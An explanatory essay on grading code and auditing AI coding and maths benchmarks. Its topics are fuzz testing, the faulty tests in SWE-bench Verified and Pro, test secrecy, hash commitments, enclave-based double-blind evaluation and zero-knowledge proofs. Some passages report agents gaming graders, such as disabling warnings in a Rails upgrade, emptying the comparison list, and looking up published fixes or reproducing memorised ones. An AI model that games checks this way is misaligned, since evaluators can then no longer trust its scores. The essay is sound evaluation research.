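| The items are in order and there are three of them | [0, 0, 0] |
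| The items are in order and the same values appear | [1, 3] |
| The items are in order and each appears as often as in the input | None |

Even the last check fails if the submission can alter the list the grader compares against. The submission can empty that list and return an empty list, so the two match.

This method suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a grader can multiply proposed factors together or follow a proposed route through a maze. To check that the route is the shortest, though, it needs the shortest length, which usually has to come from a reference implementation. Checking a count of the primes below *x* is no easier than finding it, since the grader would have to count them itself.

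Property checks are especially useful when a question has several correct answers, because a condition such as "this route reaches the exit" accepts every valid answer. Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2018) describe an earlier exercise by Goldwasser, who ran students' test inputs through every student's program and the instructor's own. He noted that comparing outputs this way is difficult when they are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can lead to different outputs.

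In larger projects, it is hard to choose properties that only working software has. Zeng and colleagues asked agents to upgrade a web application to newer versions of Rails, a web framework, and remove its outdated code. An early grader checked that the application gave no warnings about outdated code, and a submission passed by switching the warnings off. The grader now captures warnings inside the running program, where that setting has no effect.

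Their other graders guard against similar shortcuts. Most elements on a web page have the layout value `display: block`, so a program that always printed it would often be right. The grader therefore gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct. For the programming language Lua, the tests include programs that should stop with an error, because otherwise an interpreter that ignored failed checks could pass by running every program to the end.

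### Rare cases and varying scores

*Fuzz Testing Projects in Massive Courses* (Sridhara, Hou and colleagues, 2016) measured how many errors random inputs catch and miss. About 1,400 students at Berkeley wrote a simulator for a dice game. Their programs were checked with nine handwritten tests and one test that ran 100 random games and compared a single hash of all the results. The random test caught errors in the programs of 656 students who had passed all nine handwritten tests.

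The researchers later ran 173,468 saved versions of the students' code on 1,000 random games each, for $7.53 in server costs. Of the 22,375 versions that failed at least one game, 71.6 per cent failed the first game and 92.7 per cent failed at least one of the first 100. The next few hundred games exposed few additional errors, but game 546 exposed many more because it was the first to require the tens digit of a three-digit number.

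If a case comes up once in 500 random inputs, a test with 100 inputs misses it 82 per cent of the time. Catching it with 95 per cent probability takes about 1,500 inputs. An instructor who knows about the case can add it by hand, and Sridhara and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test. Students also fixed errors faster with handwritten tests, in a median of 18 minutes compared with 3.4 hours for the random test, partly because the hash hid which game had failed.

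With fresh inputs, whether a faulty program passes depends partly on luck. A program that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs passes 100 random tests with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. A student who submits it five times has about a 90 per cent chance of passing at least once. Sridhara and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone the same 100 games, but acknowledged that students can hard-code the answers to a fixed set if they can see them.

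An instructor can avoid both problems by using fresh inputs for practice, then drawing one seed after the deadline and grading everyone's final submission with it. The scores are then comparable, and nobody can prepare for the inputs.

This approach requires a trusted program that already does the task, unless the grader can check a property of the output instead. In programming courses, the instructor's solution can usually serve as that program, and for a task to speed up existing software, the original version can. A request for a new feature often has no such program. The task must also define one correct result for each input, including how to break ties, or the grader will reject valid answers. A mistake in the reference implementation is harder to notice than one in an answer file, because nobody sees the expected outputs before they are used for grading.

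## Checking expected outputs that outsiders cannot see

Students who can't see the expected outputs can't report a mistake in them, such as 2.263068 instead of 2.236068 for the square root of 5. The main objection to secrecy is that wrong or unfair tests go unnoticed and the public has to trust whoever holds them.

A test can be unfair even when its expected output is right. Suppose the hidden tests for `root` also call a function named `initial_guess`, which is in the instructor's solution but is never mentioned in the exercise. Students who organised their code differently then fail even though they made no mistake.

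### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench had many unfair tests. In 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, covering 138 of the 500. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent).

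In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One problem involves changing a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests import a function from the original fix by name, `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description. A solver who chooses another name fails before the grader compares any output. In another 26 problems, the tests checked behaviour missing from the description. One problem's description covered only one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other seven had various faults.

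The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked these 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. An unfair test makes a problem look hard, so the sample probably contains more unfair tests than the remaining 362 problems. The 82 known cases are 16.4 per cent of the full set, so the true share is at least that high. The sample would also tend to miss tests that accept wrong programs, because o3 would usually pass them.

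### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro

After that audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

This audit began with all 731 tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those in two ways:

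| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents investigated, and a researcher made the final judgment | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers reviewed each task | 249 | 34.1% |

The figure of about 30 per cent is OpenAI's own estimate and lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate excludes any faults in them. However, engineers reviewing flagged tasks may overcount faults because they expect to find some. OpenAI asked them to judge the tasks before reading the filter's analysis, which should have reduced this effect.

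OpenAI also sells models that the benchmark ranks, so a separate check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests are too weak, which makes them easier. Without those tasks, its two figures fall to about 23 and 25 per cent, close to the top of the audit's range.

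A model can sometimes pass a broken task. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed some of them, and they account for at least 10 points of its score. Weak tests may explain some of these passes. Copying may explain more, since Cursor found that agents often looked up the published fix, which contains any function names the tests require.

### Hiding tests from solvers but not from reviewers

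In both benchmarks, the agent is not supposed to see the tests while it works, but reviewers can read the tests and the reference solutions. An evaluator can therefore hide tests from the solver and still let reviewers check them. OpenAI's audit didn't cover the SWE-bench Pro tasks that come from private code. Those tasks may have similar faults, but outsiders can't check them.

Reviewers with access to the expected outputs can still miss faults. Three engineers had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and the benchmark was in wide use for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. Faults that reviewers do find may also go unfixed. The person who audited SWE-bench Pro reported the problems to its maintainers and received no reply.

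Outside reviewers also cannot see most of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, because only 12 of its 338 problems are public. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that a June update addressed errors in 42 per cent. Epoch AI deserves credit for looking for errors and publishing what it found, but outsiders could have checked only the public problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset of it, so one of the companies that FrontierMath ranks can see more of the problems than its competitors or the public can.

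### Why evaluators keep tests private

Evaluators who keep their tests private reply that published tests end up in training data. OpenAI looked for this by having GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the reference fix or exact wording from the task description. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of both the description and the fix. GPT-5 had the reference fix and could have leaked it in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI does not report what share of tasks the models had memorised.

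Memorisation also makes unfair tests more harmful. One task requires an `edit_only` parameter that the instructions don't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had gained this parameter around that version. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. An honest solver with no memory of the project would fail such tests, so they partly measure what a model saw in training.

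Unpublished tests can still leak, because an evaluator has to send a company the questions to test its model over the internet. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had exposed 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models in this way. In code grading, the evaluator can at least withhold the expected outputs, because the comparison doesn't happen on the company's servers. The company would still have the task descriptions and could pay engineers to solve them.

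Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, makes the same argument about a new chemistry benchmark. Its head of policy says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so the company withholds the data.

### Private content and public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a Stanford-led group (Truong, Wang and colleagues) recommends a compromise in which a benchmark's content stays private and its design is published. The content is the questions, the answers, the rule for comparing outputs with answers, and the method of calculating the final score. The design is a statement of what the benchmark should measure, with evidence that it does so.

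They compare benchmarking to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The benchmark's creator chooses a rule *f* that gives a reward *f*(*x*) for a model *x*. The developer then adapts the model at some cost *c*(*x*), and does best by maximising

*f*(*x*) − *c*(*x*)

In the square-root exercise, a lookup table written in a few minutes earns the full reward if the instructor publishes the five test inputs. The table earns almost nothing if the instructor draws hidden inputs at random, so writing a real function becomes the better choice.

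Truong and colleagues review several economic models that support secrecy. In one, the scoring rule must be partly random to best balance accurate classification against the effort of adapting to the rule. In another, the evaluator announces two possible weightings of the criteria and picks one at random, which leads a cautious developer to spread effort across all the criteria. This can work better than any transparent scheme if the developer knows more than the evaluator about its own strengths.

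In other models, hiding a rule can make its results less accurate when the evaluator doesn't know what the people being judged believe about it. Those people may also pool their results to infer the rule, which gives an advantage to those with better-informed partners. Truong and colleagues conclude that some secrecy is better in most models when the aim is to prevent gaming, but acknowledge that this depends on the assumptions. Much of this theory concerns people adapting to an automated classifier, so it supports the proposal only by analogy.

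Their five case studies range from HELM, a Stanford benchmark that publishes nearly everything, to Scale AI's private leaderboards. They regard the SAT, an American university admissions test, as a good precedent. Its publisher keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

Publishing the benchmark's design, as the paper proposes, would not have exposed the faults in SWE-bench Verified. The design could accurately describe the benchmark as a test of whether agents can fix real bugs, even though the private tests required `get_annotation`. The paper also mentions outside audits, and an auditor who can read the private content could find such faults. It is unclear about the scoring rule, which it includes in the private content but elsewhere recommends publishing.

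### Auditing a random sample

Rajore and colleagues suggest that the auditor choose *k* tests at random and ask the owner to reveal only those. If a share *g* of a large set is sound, the chance that all *k* chosen tests are sound is about *g*^*k*. With *g* at 95 per cent and *k* at 100, this is 0.6 per cent, so a clean sample is strong evidence that more than 95 per cent of the set is sound.

Much smaller samples can detect serious problems. If 30 per cent of the tests are broken, ten random tests include at least one broken test 97 per cent of the time. Recognising a broken test is harder. The engineers who selected SWE-bench Verified read every problem and still let through at least 82 with serious faults.

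A dishonest owner could replace bad tests with good ones after seeing which tests the auditor chose. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues have the owner publish a commitment to every test before the auditor chooses. The owner then opens only the chosen commitments, so the other tests stay secret.

### Committing to a secret test set

An evaluator can use the same method to show the public that it didn't change a secret test set after seeing the scores:

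1. For each test, the evaluator hashes the input, the expected output and a long random value together. It does the same for the grading code and the tolerance.
2. It publishes the digests in a place where it cannot later alter them, then tests the models and reports the scores.
3. When it retires the set, perhaps because repeated scoring has worn it out, it publishes the tests, the grading code and the random values.
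4. Anyone can recompute the digests and compare them with the published ones.

The grading code and tolerance have to be included because changing either can turn a fail into a pass while every expected output stays the same.

If the digests match, the evaluator has revealed the same tests that it fixed at the start. A match does not show that the answers are correct. If an instructor mistypes 2.236068 as 2.263068 before committing, the digests will still match. A match also doesn't show that the evaluator selected the tests fairly. The evaluator could try 1,000 tests on several models, keep the 200 on which a paying client does best, and then publish the commitment. It could also commit to ten sets and later reveal the one with the most convenient result, so readers should insist that it open every commitment it made.

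The commitment can't show who has read the tests, either. An evaluator could give a developer an early copy, and the digests would still match. Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the reported scores came from the committed tests. They can rerun the tests once the tests are public, but only if the same models are still available.

If an evaluator corrects errors while the set is in use, as Epoch AI did, the new tests no longer match the old digests. The evaluator should then publish a second commitment and keep the first. When both sets become public, readers can see what changed and judge whether the changes favoured anyone.

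*Benchmarking is Broken* proposes releasing all retired questions so that the community can check them against earlier commitments. The public would therefore discover faulty tests only after people had relied on the scores. Rajore and colleagues suggest opening a random sample to an auditor at the start, which would reveal some faults earlier.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

A commitment does not hide the questions from a company whose model has to read them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test in which Google could not see the evaluators' questions and the evaluators could not see Google's model. The partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, which works on AI auditing.

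*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that brings the model and the questions together inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory. The chip also signs a hash of the running software. Before sending in any data, both parties check this hash to confirm that the software is the version they agreed to. The enclave then runs the model on the questions and releases only the agreed results. In one trial, the partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on safety questions that no model had seen before.

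The evaluators still have to trust several parties. The method assumes that the cloud provider and the chip makers don't collude. In this pilot the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the report of what software was running. Some of Google's code was proprietary and the evaluators could not inspect it. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published source code.

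The enclave also does not check whether a test is fair. AVERI's staff judged the model's answers themselves, so the public has to trust their judgment. However, an enclave could link scores to a committed test set because, as Rajore and colleagues point out, it can check the tests against the published commitment before running them.

Rajore and colleagues also tested a purely cryptographic method, which doesn't require trust in a chip maker. On a language model with seven billion parameters, it took 12.3 seconds per question, compared with 0.05 seconds in an enclave, and sent about 199 terabytes of data for 5,153 questions. They call this overhead "tractable", but it would be hard to justify for a coding agent that runs for hours.

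### P4Bench

In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues publish the questions and keep only the answers private. A company submits a zero-knowledge proof that its answer is correct, and anyone can verify the proof without learning the answer.

*P4Bench* uses two kinds of problem whose answers are easy to check. In one, the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. In the other, the discrete logarithm problem, the solver must find an unknown exponent. For example, one might have to find a whole number *x* such that 3^*x* leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. The answer 3 works because 3³ is 27. The proof tests the answer against the question, so there is no answer key that could contain a mistake. Outsiders can therefore check correctness, which a commitment does not let them do.

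However, a correct answer doesn't show who or what found it. A company could solve the formula with an ordinary program and submit the proof as its model's work, so the public still has to trust the company's account of how it got the answer. The company could also train its next model on the answer. And most programming tasks have no such simple check. To prove that an agent has added a feature correctly, someone must first decide what the feature should do in every case, and the tests in SWE-bench went wrong at this step.
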